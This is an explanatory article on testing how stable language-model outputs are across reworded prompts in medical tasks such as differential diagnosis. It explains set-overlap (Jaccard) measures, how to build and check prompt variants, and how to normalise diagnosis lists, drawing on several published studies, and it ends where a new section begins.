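# Measuring the stability of AI outputs when there is no single right answer: set-overlap ratios across prompt variants

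## Why measure stability when there is no single right answer

Stability testing evaluates a language model, software that writes text in reply to a request (a prompt), on tasks that have several acceptable answers. The evaluator gives the model the same case in several wordings and measures how much the answers change, without first deciding which answer is correct. The approach suits tasks whose answer is a list, such as the findings that matter in a patient's record or the possible causes of a symptom (a differential diagnosis).

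Doctors in different settings may want different lists of the possible causes of one patient's chest pain. An emergency doctor wants the dangerous causes at the top, even the unlikely ones. *Chest pain prevalence, causes, and disposition in the emergency department*, a study of a regional hospital in Pretoria, lists these dangerous causes: acute coronary syndromes (heart attacks and closely related conditions), aortic dissection, pulmonary embolism, ruptured aortic aneurysm and tension pneumothorax. A family doctor sees a different mix of patients. *Causes of chest pain in primary care* (Haasenritter, Biroga and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 11 studies covering about 6,500 patients. Among the studies with a low risk of bias, chest wall syndrome (pain from the muscles, ribs and joints of the chest) accounted for 24.5 to 49.8% of cases, psychogenic causes for 9.5 to 18.2%, and acute coronary syndrome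 for only 1.5 to 3.6%. A heart specialist sees patients whom other doctors have already screened. Haasenritter and colleagues quote medians of 52% for stable coronary heart disease and 37% for acute coronary syndrome from an earlier review of mostly hospital and emergency studies, so a specialist may want fine distinctions among heart conditions and have little use for an entry on chest wall pain.

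*Chest pain in general practice or in the hospital emergency department* (Buntinx, Knockaert and colleagues, 2001) compared two of these settings, with 320 patients from Flemish general practices and 580 from the emergency department of a teaching hospital in the same area. Serious lung and cardiovascular diseases were more common at the hospital, while digestive, musculoskeletal and psychological causes were more common in general practice. Within the hospital, serious heart disease was least common among patients who came on their own and most common among those who arrived by ambulance. The lists of possible causes still overlap, and a family doctor has to consider heart disease too, since *Frequency of chest pain in primary care* (2017) reports a life-threatening cause in 8.4% of 281 patients. In 23.1% of cases in that study, the working diagnosis differed in a major way from the final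 one, so an answer key written at the first visit would not match one written after the tests.

### Accuracy and stability

Accuracy is how well outputs match a reference answer, one fixed in advance as correct. Machine-learning researchers often call this answer the ground truth. Stability is how little outputs change when something that should not matter changes.

The distinction between stability and accuracy resembles an older one in measurement theory, between reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures the right thing. A blood-pressure cuff that is too narrow for the patient's arm tends to read consistently too high, so its readings are reliable but not valid. Stability is a form of reliability, while accuracy is evidence of validity, provided the reference answer is sound.

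That proviso is serious in medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites studies of pathologists reading breast biopsies. Different pathologists reached 75.3% concordance overall and 48% on borderline cases with atypia (abnormal-looking cells). When a pathologist reread the same atypia slide later, the two readings agreed only 53% of the time. If one such reading is used as the reference answer, every accuracy score based on it inherits that unreliability.

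### The argument for stability

The argument has three steps.

1. Competent experts who see the same case write different lists, so a single answer key marks some acceptable answers as wrong.
2. The facts about the patient and the purpose of the list determine what belongs on it. A change of wording that leaves both alone gives no reason for a different list.
3. An evaluator can find out whether the list changed by comparing outputs with one another, which requires no answer key.

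*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) offers unusually direct evidence for the claim about experts. The researchers collected 360 chats between a patient and a doctor. In half of them, two experts acted out a scenario. In the other half, an actor played the patient and a language model played the doctor. Seven resident physicians then read every chat and wrote three diagnoses for each, in their own words. A trained classifier was used to determine whether two phrases named the same diagnosis, and its results matched the judgment of medical experts on 98% of 1,469 test pairs.

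One measure was the share of chats in which two lists had at least one diagnosis in common. For each model, Kopanichuk and colleagues averaged this share over its pairings with the seven doctors, then divided by the average over the 21 pairs of doctors. A result above 1 means the model agrees with the doctors more than they agree with each other. Six of the eight models scored above 1, with DeepSeek-V3 highest at 1.16 and GPT-4o at 1.13; the lowest scored 0.91. Newer models have replaced all eight, but the finding about the doctors does not depend on them. The doctors' agreement scores varied more from colleague to colleague than any model's scores varied from doctor to doctor, in some comparisons several times more. A model's absolute score could change several-fold depending on which doctor supplied the answer key.

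This is strong evidence against relying on one expert's answer key, but weaker evidence that all seven lists were acceptable. Some of the spread must have been error, because the physicians were still in training and, in the acted chats, the person playing the patient had a particular disease in mind.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed HealthBench, a large dataset in which physicians judge whether a model's response meets a stated criterion, and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in the grades, so strict and lenient graders were not the main reason for the splits. Physicians split on 13.4% of cases with genuine medical ambiguity and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, but on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous. The chest-pain lists differ partly because nobody has told the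 doctors where the patient is. Stating the setting should therefore remove some disagreement, though probably not most of it, because these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation.

Scoring against a single answer key can also overstate a model's performance. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied dermatology, where the reference is often a set of differential diagnoses. Reducing that set to one label made the models they examined look better than the evidence warranted.

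The claim that wording alone should not change the output is easier to accept. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) require a clinical model to give consistent outputs for equivalent descriptions, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". This requirement does not cover changes that bear on the case, such as moving the patient from a clinic to an ambulance, which may justify a different list.

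Even when several lists are acceptable, a model can do harm by switching between them, because the person who asks usually sees only one. Suppose pulmonary embolism appears on the list when the note has "short of breath" but not when it has "breathless". Whether anyone considers an embolism then depends on the typist's choice of words. Swapping one remote possibility for another at the margins of a list matters less, but a plain count of shared items treats that swap the same as losing the embolism.

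In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) tested extraction from hospital discharge summaries without an answer key, so no doctor had to annotate the notes. Murin ran three prompts requesting the same information on each of two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. One prompt was written in continuous prose, one was a questionnaire, and one asked for quotations from the note before the answers. Rewording the prompt changed the extracted main reason for admission on roughly one note in eight, while changing the model's size changed it on close to half. Murin also traced most of the disagreement on yes/no items to the form being filled in. That disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented", so the answers mostly agreed on whether a finding was present and differed in how they recorded its absence.

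Stability measures add information even where accuracy scores exist. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes how Errica and colleagues used measures of sensitivity and consistency to find hard examples and weak categories that accuracy alone did not reveal.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. A test oracle is a way of telling whether a program's output is correct, and many programs have no practical one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points, x and y, in a network. On a large network, it is difficult to check that no shorter path exists. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. A tester who doesn't know the true distance can still run the program in both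 directions, and if the two results differ, the program has a bug.

The example applies well to lists of diagnoses. Chen and colleagues compare the distances and allow the paths to differ, because two paths of equal length are both correct. Similarly, a comparison of diagnosis lists has to count synonyms as the same diagnosis. They also warn that the reversal test does not apply to a network with one-way links, where the distance back may correctly differ. So the tester has to know that a change to the input should not affect the output before treating a changed output as a fault.

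Engineers call the expected relationship a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines it as a necessary property of a function over a sequence of inputs and their outputs. For a diagnosis task, the original wording is the source input, the rewording is the follow-up input, and the relation is that both lead to the same set of diagnoses. A model can satisfy this relation and still be wrong, just as a program that returned zero for every pair of points would pass the reversal test. Unlike most programs, language models may also answer an identical prompt differently each time. A test for strict equality could therefore fail even if the wording stayed the same, so evaluators measure the degree of overlap instead.

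Yu (2013), in *Stability*, makes a similar case in statistics, arguing that a scientific result should survive "reasonable" perturbations to the data and the method. The main example comes from brain imaging. A volunteer watches films in a scanner for about two hours, and a statistical model selects the visual features that seem to drive activity at each spot in the brain. The experimenter could just as easily have stopped ten minutes sooner, so the list of features should not depend on those ten minutes. The standard selection method predicted brain activity well but gave unstable lists. A method that accounted for stability selected 60% fewer features and lost 1.3% of predictive performance. Yu adds that stability is well defined only relative to a particular aim and perturbation, so calling a model "stable" means little unless the evaluator states what changed.

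Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, extended the principle to the human choices in an analysis, from framing the question to cleaning the data. Their test is whether another researcher who made different but appropriate choices would reach similar conclusions, where "appropriate" means well justified by knowledge of the field and of how the data arose. They check results against reality separately, by predicting new observations, much as measurement theory separates validity from reliability. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025) continues the framework, called PCS after its three principles: predictability, computability and stability.

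### Alternatives and their costs

A panel of experts can judge whole lists. In *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, three doctors read each case and rated every list from poor to excellent without knowing whether a person or a machine had written it. They could mark a list down for including irrelevant diseases, a fault that a simple search for the correct diagnosis would miss. But a panel has to read every new output, so each change of model or prompt takes more of the doctors' time.

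Rubrics, which are written criteria that a good answer should meet, are easier to reuse because another model can do the grading, but they still take a lot of expert work. To check the grading in HealthBench, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 34 criteria. Graders also disagreed about whether responses met individual criteria. Agreement among the physicians, and between physicians and the grading model, ranged from 55 to 75%. Only two physicians graded the response in 94.1% of cases, so most disagreements had no majority view.

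Another option is to widen the answer key into a set of acceptable answers. For *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, 19 board-certified specialists with a median of 14 years' experience listed five to ten diagnoses per case, but only one specialist reviewed each case, so the longer key still recorded one person's opinion. If several experts review each case, an evaluator can score a model against the full spread of their opinions. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes measures that do this instead of using a majority vote. The calculation takes little compute, but collecting the expert labels is expensive. A set compiled for an emergency department would also need revision before use in a family practice.

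Stability testing mainly requires computing time and some expert checking that the reworded prompts mean the same thing, but it does not directly measure whether the lists are right.

### The method in outline

The evaluator writes several prompt variants for each case, wording or framing the same task differently, and extracts an item set from each output, made up of its distinct diagnoses, findings or recommendations. The Jaccard ratio |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| divides the number of items two sets share by the number of distinct items in either, so two lists of five diagnoses with four in common score 4/6, or 0.67. The mean pairwise overlap is the average of this ratio over all pairs of outputs for a case. The evaluator also reruns identical prompts and computes the overlap between those outputs as a run-to-run baseline. If reruns overlap at 0.80 and variants at 0.67, the prompt effect is the difference,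 0.13. Both figures are needed because outputs can be stable across reruns but not across prompts. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), where models chose genes from a fixed table of results, outputs could be highly stable across reruns of each prompt and still shift markedly between prompts. The evaluator then puts an interval around the average by bootstrapping, or recomputing it on many samples drawn with replacement from the data. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports Jaccard ratios with 95% intervals from 10,000 such samples.

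## Making the prompt variants

To make prompt variants without changing the task or the facts of the case, the evaluator has to decide what to vary, write the variants, and check that they still mean the same thing.

### What can be varied

Changes to punctuation, spacing and letter case are the least likely to affect meaning. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages by five mechanical rules. They turned every full stop into an exclamation mark, put the text in all capitals or all lower case, added typing errors at 3% of character positions, and inserted stray spaces or line breaks at 1.5%. A random typo can still do harm if it falls in a drug's name. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) makes such edits increasingly heavy, from one misplaced comma to a sentence so full of brackets and semicolons that a person would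 struggle to read it. The layout of the request can vary too, as in Murin's prose, questionnaire and quotation-first prompts.

A paraphrase changes the words or the grammar. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* gives harmless examples, such as writing "five mg" for "5 mg", or "It was the nurse who administered the drug" for "The nurse administered the drug". Translating between medical and everyday language is riskier because the everyday term is often vaguer.

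Variants can also change the order of information, for instance by putting the patient's history after the current symptoms. Alkaeed and colleagues cite a study by Hager and colleagues in which clinical models' performance varied by 5 to 18% with the order of information and by 8 to 50% with phrasing. Order matters medically when it conveys a sequence of events. Chest pain that begins after violent vomiting suggests a torn oesophagus, while vomiting that begins after chest pain fits a heart attack.

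Tone is harder to separate from content. *The Medium is the Message* rewrites a message about a rash to begin "Oh god, I've developed a rash" in one version and "I think I've developed a rash" in another. The second makes the patient sound anxious, but it also makes the rash slightly less certain. Rewriting a patient's whole style of speech can also change the content.

A prompt often gives the model a role, such as "You are an oncologist". Changing the role to a family doctor implies a different kind of patient, and the chest-pain figures show why that might justify a different list. Instructions about urgency or acceptable risk change the task more, since they call for different advice.

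Finally, the evaluator can change or remove personal details that seem irrelevant to the illness, such as the patient's gender. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues first excluded conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian and prostate cancer, which cut one dataset from 100 cases to 61 and another from 175 to 147. Even with this filter, changing the gender may justify a small change in a list of likely causes, because many common diseases affect both sexes at different rates.

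*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) handles this range by separating cosmetic paraphrases from those that add a constraint, such as a location, and reporting the overlap for each group. When the paraphrases added constraints, the recommended items had a mean Jaccard ratio of about 0.13. This low figure is unsurprising because the requests were different. Pooling them with the cosmetic paraphrases would have made the system look less stable than it was.

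### Writing and checking the variants

People can write variants by hand, a program can apply fixed rules, or a language model can rewrite the prompt. Fixed rules take little effort to apply and give repeatable results, but they don't account for context. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, an automatic step that replaced medical terms with their closest synonyms correctly changed "fever" to "pyrexia", but it also changed "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, to "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it.

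The replacement passed because the program chose synonyms by embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Comparing these numbers is a good way to detect a shared topic but a poor way to detect a reversed claim. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as highly similar.

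*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several checks on a text-grading prompt and four paraphrases of it. The average embedding similarity between the prompts was 0.93, well above the common cut-off of 0.80, although the prompts shared few words. Three language models rated the pairs as 79 to 84% similar. Human annotators, who judged whether two prompts called for the same task, gave an average score of 76 out of 100. These results suggest that the paraphrases were mostly sound, but an average doesn't show which pairs fell short, so an evaluator needs a judgment on each variant to reject the bad ones.

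A different kind of check is whether experts would act differently on the two versions. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the gender or tone of patient cases and recruited ten physicians to read the originals and the rewrites. For each version, three physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers then scored the models again on only the cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 percentage points after the rewrites and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the physicians' rose by 0.8.

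The physicians' figure is biased in their favor, because the filter had removed every case on which their majority decision changed. The models' result is more informative, because they changed their advice on cases where the physicians' majority did not. But as the researchers acknowledge, an unchanged yes-or-no decision does not prove that two versions are clinically equivalent. Both might call for a visit but suggest different diseases. Testing diagnosis lists would require the physicians to write a list for each version.

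### A full example

Alkaeed and colleagues built the most elaborate checking procedure among these studies. They began with 200 multiple-choice medical questions, half from a dataset based on the United States medical licensing exam (MedQA) and half from one about diagnosis (DiagnosisQA). GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in ten ways:

- expanding abbreviations, or introducing them
- translating clinical terms into everyday ones, or the reverse
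- reordering the sentence, or switching from active to passive voice
- reframing the question
- changing the documentation style or the format
- trimming redundant words

The instructions prohibited changing numbers, units, negation, timing, side of the body, severity, drugs or doses. The answer options kept their wording and order. If a rewrite was almost identical to the original or to an earlier rewrite, the program tried again, up to three times.

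The main check used natural language inference, in which a model estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The original prompt and the rewrite had to imply each other. "The patient has a fever of 39°C" implies "The patient has a fever", but not the reverse, so checking both directions would catch a rewrite that dropped the temperature. Alkaeed and colleagues ran three inference models and kept a rewrite if at least two of them gave implication a probability of 0.85 or more in each direction and contradiction a low probability.

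This step cut the 2,000 rewrites to 1,776. Two language models then reviewed the remaining rewrites and rejected 23. A clinician who could not see the models' decisions reviewed the same rewrites and rejected 15. The clinician then re-examined the models' 23 rejections and reinstated eight, leaving 1,761 rewrites.

The inference models therefore made nearly all the rejections, and nobody checked the 224 rewrites they discarded, some of which may have been acceptable. If these models tended to reject the rewrites that differed most from the original prompts, the remaining ones would be unusually close to the originals, and the models under test would look more stable than they are. The procedure also relied on a single clinician, so it doesn't show how often two clinicians would disagree about whether a rewrite preserved the meaning.

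The researchers tested 16 open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than today's leading systems. They took as the answer whichever option letter the model gave the highest probability. Because this involves no random sampling, every changed answer can be traced to the rewording. They used three measures:

- Meaning-preserving variation sensitivity is the share of a question's rewrites that change the model's answer. If two of eight rewrites change it, the score is 2/8, or 0.25.
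- Confidence variation is the average change in the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer.
- Worst-case instability is 1 for a question if the model is right on some wordings and wrong on others, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the other two, it requires a reference answer.

On average, 7 to 17% of rewrites changed a model's answer, depending on the model and dataset. Worst-case instability affected 15 to 37% of questions. Reframing the question and translating clinical terms into everyday language caused the most changes, while abbreviations and passive voice caused few. Confidence was a poor warning sign because models often stayed about as confident when their answers changed.

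Medical training made no consistent difference to sensitivity. The researchers compared seven medical models with general models of the same family and size on both datasets. Only one of the 14 comparisons was statistically significant at the usual threshold, and it favoured the general model. Fourteen independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about half the time.

How a model is run can matter as much as the choice of model. The main results came from models compressed to save memory. LLaMA 3.1 8B changed its answer on 7% of DiagnosisQA rewrites when compressed, but on only 3% at full precision.

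Multiple-choice answers either match or differ, so none of these measures captures partial overlap. An evaluator can use the same rewrites for lists of diagnoses by replacing "the answer changed" with one minus the Jaccard ratio.

### Results from other designs

An earlier study made only a tiny edit to its prompts, but its design was incomplete. Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues (2024), in *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of human genes and asked which biological functions the genes shared. They ran each prompt twice, with three hashes as the end marker in the first run and three equals signs in the second, and computed the Jaccard ratio between the two sets of terms. The average ratios ranged from 0.038 for GPT-3 to 0.219 for GPT-4, both when the model saw only the gene names. For two lists of ten terms, a ratio of 0.219 means fewer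 than four terms in common.

The researchers did not run the original prompt twice, so they cannot separate the effect of the equals signs from ordinary run-to-run change. They had set the models to their least random setting, which reduces such change but does not always eliminate it. A second run with the three hashes would have provided the missing comparison. Without it, the study shows how inconsistent those older models were but provides almost no evidence about the effect of end markers.

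The scoring may also have lowered the ratios. The program did not match "myelin sheath maintenance" to the standard term "myelination", although the researchers considered them essentially the same. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found this problem more widely in *Flaw or Artifact?*, which tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. They attributed much of the reported prompt sensitivity to rigid scoring that missed correct answers worded differently.

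*The Medium is the Message* measures how often changing a prompt alters a model's advice, then subtracts how often the advice changes when the original prompt is resampled. The gene study lacks this comparison. The researchers applied nine changes to 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. Five were the mechanical edits, and a small language model, Llama-3-8B, made the other four by swapping or removing the patient's gender and making the tone more colourful or more uncertain. They sampled three answers per prompt from each of four models, including GPT-4.

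Colourful language changed the advice on whether the patient could manage at home 12.9 percentage points more often than resampling did, and the advice on whether to see a clinician 5.4 points more often. But it is also one of the edits most likely to change the content, because the rewriting prompt asked for words such as "really" and "very", which can make a symptom sound worse. The effect of letter case is better evidence of instability, because changing the case doesn't change the facts. Capitals changed the advice on managing at home 5.4 points more often than resampling did, and lower case 6.0 points more often.

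In *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, Harada (2026) tested three open models small enough to run on a hospital's own computer. The models were given six invented acute-care cases, including pneumonia progressing to sepsis, each with three stages. At every stage the model assigned probabilities to ten diagnoses and eight actions. Harada compared a neutral prompt with 20 variants that changed features such as politeness, punctuation, persona, urgency, audience and tolerance of risk, and ran everything three times.

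Harada measured the differences with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The averages ranged from 0.126 to 0.306 across the models and three versions of the surrounding instructions. Actions shifted more than diagnoses in every combination of model and version. By the last stage, the model's top action differed from the one under the neutral prompt in 25 to 58% of comparisons. The wording that changed the output most varied by model. A request for brevity had the largest effect on DeepSeek-R1 14B in two of the three versions, while a marker of politeness had the largest effect on gpt-oss 20B in one version.

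Some of this change may be appropriate. A prompt that stresses urgency or caution gives a reason to choose a different action even if the likely diagnosis is the same, which could explain part of the gap between actions and diagnoses. Harada does not report the distance between repeated runs of the neutral prompt, so the averages include an unknown amount of run-to-run variation. The conversation also carried over from one stage to the next, so an early difference could influence later answers.

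### How many variants, and which ones

These studies used between two and 21 wordings, and none establishes a number that suits every task. The right number depends partly on the measure. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the share of questions with one consistent answer fell steadily as the researchers added up to five paraphrases. Some of that decline is arithmetic, because an added paraphrase can break perfect agreement but can't restore it, though the researchers took it as a sign that paraphrasing increasingly confuses models. If each rewording had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, 59% of questions would keep the same answer through five rewordings, and only 35% through ten. Worst-case instability also can't improve as variants are added, so scores on either measure are comparable only if they come from the same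 number of variants.

With few variants, mean pairwise overlap depends heavily on each one, though adding variants does not by itself lower it. Each of *k* variants appears in a share 2/*k* of the pairs. Suppose one of three wordings is odd, and its output overlaps with each of the others at 0.3, while those two overlap with each other at 0.9. The mean is 0.50. If the odd wording is instead one of ten, and the other nine all overlap with one another at 0.9, the mean is 0.78.

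Hand-picking a few wordings can also bias the result this way, even if nobody falsifies anything. With three variants, an evaluator who includes the odd wording reports 0.50, and one who replaces it with a third ordinary wording reports 0.90.

Choosing variants by their results has a similar effect. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) used four variants of each question and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed on it. Six of 321 questions were discarded because the researchers could not find four such variants. This is a reasonable way to build a hard test, but it would badly inflate an estimate of how often rewording causes trouble, since it removes the wordings that every model handled well. The inflation is probably smaller for models released later, which were not used in the selection, but it may not disappear if they share weaknesses with the original seven.

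An evaluator with a limited budget also has to divide it between variants and cases. Alkaeed and colleagues found that sensitivity varied so much between questions that its standard deviation was generally larger than its mean. Rewording rarely changed the answers to many questions, but often changed the answers to a minority. When sensitivity varies this much, a new case usually adds more information than another paraphrase of an old one. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* settled on 16 questions after repeatedly drawing samples of 4 to 128, but those were general-knowledge questions, and a varied set of patients may well require more.

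Even a large set of variants may not resemble what people write. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were more fragmentary, less direct and less polite. A language model asked for a paraphrase tends to write a complete, tidy sentence, so a set of its paraphrases may leave out the abrupt notes that a busy doctor would type. Prompts collected from the intended users would be a better source, though they seldom come in sets that describe the same patient.

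The evaluator can at least set up the test so that they cannot choose variants by their results. To do this, they list the kinds of change that users are likely to make, write more variants of each kind than the test requires, reject those that alter the meaning, and draw the final set at random before any model under test has seen the variants. If they also report the overlap separately for each kind of change, readers can discount the changes of role or tone that might have justified a different answer.

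## Turning outputs into comparable sets

The Jaccard ratio compares sets, so the evaluator must first turn each text output from the language model into a set by deciding which phrases count as items and when two phrases name the same item. These decisions can change the score more than rewording the prompt does.

Suppose two prompt variants for a patient with chest pain produce these lists:

- heart attack, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection
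- myocardial infarction, acute coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection

"Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are synonyms, while acute coronary syndrome also covers unstable angina, which has not yet damaged the heart muscle. The overlap between the lists depends on how the evaluator handles these terms:

| Rule | Shared items | Items in either set | Jaccard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
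| Compare the exact wording | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Merge "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Also count a heart attack as an acute coronary syndrome | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Count all diseases of the heart and blood vessels as one item | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Every row compares the same two lists. Under the last rule, either list would also match a list of varicose veins and high blood pressure, so a perfect score can mean the categories are just too broad to show a difference.

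### From text to items

An output usually mixes its diagnoses with explanation, and it may name a disease only to dismiss it. Suppose the first output mentions aortic dissection but calls it unlikely. If the evaluator leaves out dismissed diseases, the ratio in the third row falls from 1.00 to 0.67. Either rule can be reasonable, provided the evaluator applies it to every output. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), a study of rare diseases, used GPT-4o to extract the disease names and ignore the reasoning around them. The prompt can also request a structured list, as in *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026). That leaves less to interpret, although the required format becomes part of the prompt under test.

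The next step is to merge synonyms. In *H-DDx*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 22 language models for five diagnoses for each of 730 artificial patient records. The 80,300 answers contained 4,905 different phrases, which the researchers mapped to 1,507 codes in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Some of the merged phrases presumably named different conditions that share a code.

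Lim and colleagues also compared the models' lists with reference lists at four levels of the classification. The scores were around 60% for broad chapters, such as diseases of the respiratory system, but only 10 to 20% for the most specific codes. These scores measure accuracy, but the level of detail can affect the overlap between two outputs just as much.

Using broader categories can lower the ratio as well as raise it. Suppose two lists share heart attack and unstable angina, and each has one diagnosis the other lacks. They overlap at 2/4, or 0.50. Merging the two shared items into acute coronary syndrome lowers the ratio to 1/3. The evaluator should therefore choose the level of detail to suit the purpose of the list, before seeing any scores. An emergency department may need only "acute coronary syndrome", while a heart specialist may want to keep heart attack and unstable angina separate.

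Removing duplicates comes last because merging creates them. Once a heart attack counts as an acute coronary syndrome, the second chest-pain list contains that item twice. A program that counts entries instead of distinct items would find three matches among four entries and report 0.75 instead of 1.00.

### Deciding when two items match

Exact matching counts two items as the same only if their text is identical. It takes little computation and is repeatable, and nearly all its errors make outputs look less stable than they are. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, rejected it for scoring emergency diagnoses because it treats "CAD" and "coronary artery disease" as different. Searching a text for keywords has the same weakness and can make a reworded output seem to have lost information. Occasionally, exact matching makes outputs look more stable than they are, because "MS" can stand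 for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis.

Comparing the exact wording of longer texts reveals very little. In *Are LLMs reliable?*, Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the transcripts of 112 role-played consultations and asked for a clinical note on each. They ran the same prompt ten times per transcript, using settings that minimise randomness, and calculated the share of the 45 pairs of notes that were identical. The median share was 0% for three models, including GPT-4o, and 100% for three others.

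Carandang and colleagues also used BERTScore to compare the notes. BERTScore uses word embeddings to measure how similar two texts are. On this measure, the median consistency was above 96% for every model, and the researchers concluded that the notes kept their meaning even when the wording changed.

The scores do not fully support that conclusion. The models' notes also scored between 80 and 88 against notes written by experts, so two notes by different authors can score highly if they describe the same consultation under the same headings. A note that omits a drug allergy may differ from a complete one by only a few words in several hundred, which would barely lower the score. The results are good evidence that reruns resemble one another more than they resemble the experts' notes, but not that the reruns contain the same findings. To test that, the researchers would have to extract the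 findings from each note and compare the sets.

Evaluators can also use embeddings to match individual items, but this can miss true matches and accept false ones. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "RCC" with "renal cell carcinoma", the kidney cancer it stands for, using three embedding models. The similarities were 0.06, 0.25 and 0.74, so a cut-off of 0.70 would accept the pair under only one model. Negation is as much of a problem here as in checking paraphrases. *NSIDDx* (2026), which describes a diagnostic tool for clinics with few resources, reports 26 cases in which the matching step turned a denied symptom into a positive finding. In one, "No remarkable family history" became "hereditary fructose intolerance". Recording in a separate field, before matching, whether each finding is present or absent would prevent many of these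 errors.

A closed vocabulary limits the items to a fixed list. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a collection of artificial patient records, used SNOMED CT, a large standard vocabulary of clinical terms. The matching program first looked for an exact match among the official names and synonyms. If a diagnosis had no match, the program tried to convert its ICD-10 code. It then accepted near-identical spellings and, as a last resort, the closest term by embedding similarity, with a cut-off of 0.70 for diagnoses and 0.65 for findings. This procedure reduced 53,746 mentions of diagnoses to 9,623 distinct diagnoses.

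This order uses the riskiest method only for items that the other methods could not place. The clean-up is also risky because the program deletes numbers and units before comparing the spellings of findings, which would make "temperature 36°C" and "temperature 40°C" the same item.

Closed vocabularies tend to merge items that a doctor would keep apart. Li and colleagues found that 13,172 diagnosis titles from an emergency department fell into 2,152 ICD categories. One category, for fractures of the wrist and hand, covered 210 titles, so two lists could contain fractures of different bones in different hands and still match.

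Some items fit more than one entry in a standard vocabulary. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) mapped 2,190 diagnoses written by physicians to concepts in UMLS, a collection that links synonyms across medical vocabularies. They chose this level as a compromise that merges synonyms and abbreviations but keeps clinically distinct conditions separate. Even so, 148 diagnoses kept several possible concepts. In their benchmark, each model also codes its own diagnoses. In a stability test set up this way, inconsistent coding would look like inconsistent diagnosis.

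Lim and colleagues instead used a single table, coding each distinct phrase once and applying that code to every model's output. On 101 test diagnoses, embedding search alone chose the same code as clinicians 71.3% of the time. Letting GPT-4o choose among the 15 closest codes raised this to 93.1%. The researchers describe every remaining error as correct one level up in the classification, but their list includes "transient fatigue" coded as heat fatigue, which belongs to a different chapter. Such errors affect a stability score less than an accuracy score, because two outputs that use the same phrase still receive the same code. Synonyms that receive different codes still lower the overlap.

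A language model can also match items without a vocabulary by reading two lists and pairing the diagnoses that mean the same thing. If it finds *m* pairs between lists of *a* and *b* distinct items, the Jaccard ratio is *m* / (*a* + *b* − *m*). Li and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B to pair predicted diagnoses with reference ones. A second model found the same number of pairs in 89.7% of 6,975 cases, and a manual review of 100 cases agreed with Qwen3.5-27B on 94. Agreement was high, but the reference lists averaged fewer than two diagnoses, which left little room to disagree.

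The usual weakness of this method is a loose standard for how much matched items can differ in their level of detail. *SymptomAI* (2026) instructs the matching model to treat "common cold" and "unspecified viral or bacterial infection" as an ambiguous match. One prompt used by Kopanichuk and colleagues lists several relations to consider besides synonyms, such as one diagnosis being a more specific form of the other or a laboratory indicator of it. Under a lenient interpretation of this prompt, "low haemoglobin" and "anaemia" could count as the same item.

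Lenient pairing can also produce inconsistent matches. A model may match heart attack with acute coronary syndrome, and acute coronary syndrome with unstable angina, but heart attack and unstable angina are different diagnoses. The number of distinct items then depends on which lists the model compares. Converting every item to a fixed level of specificity before comparing the lists avoids this.

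### How the form affects agreement

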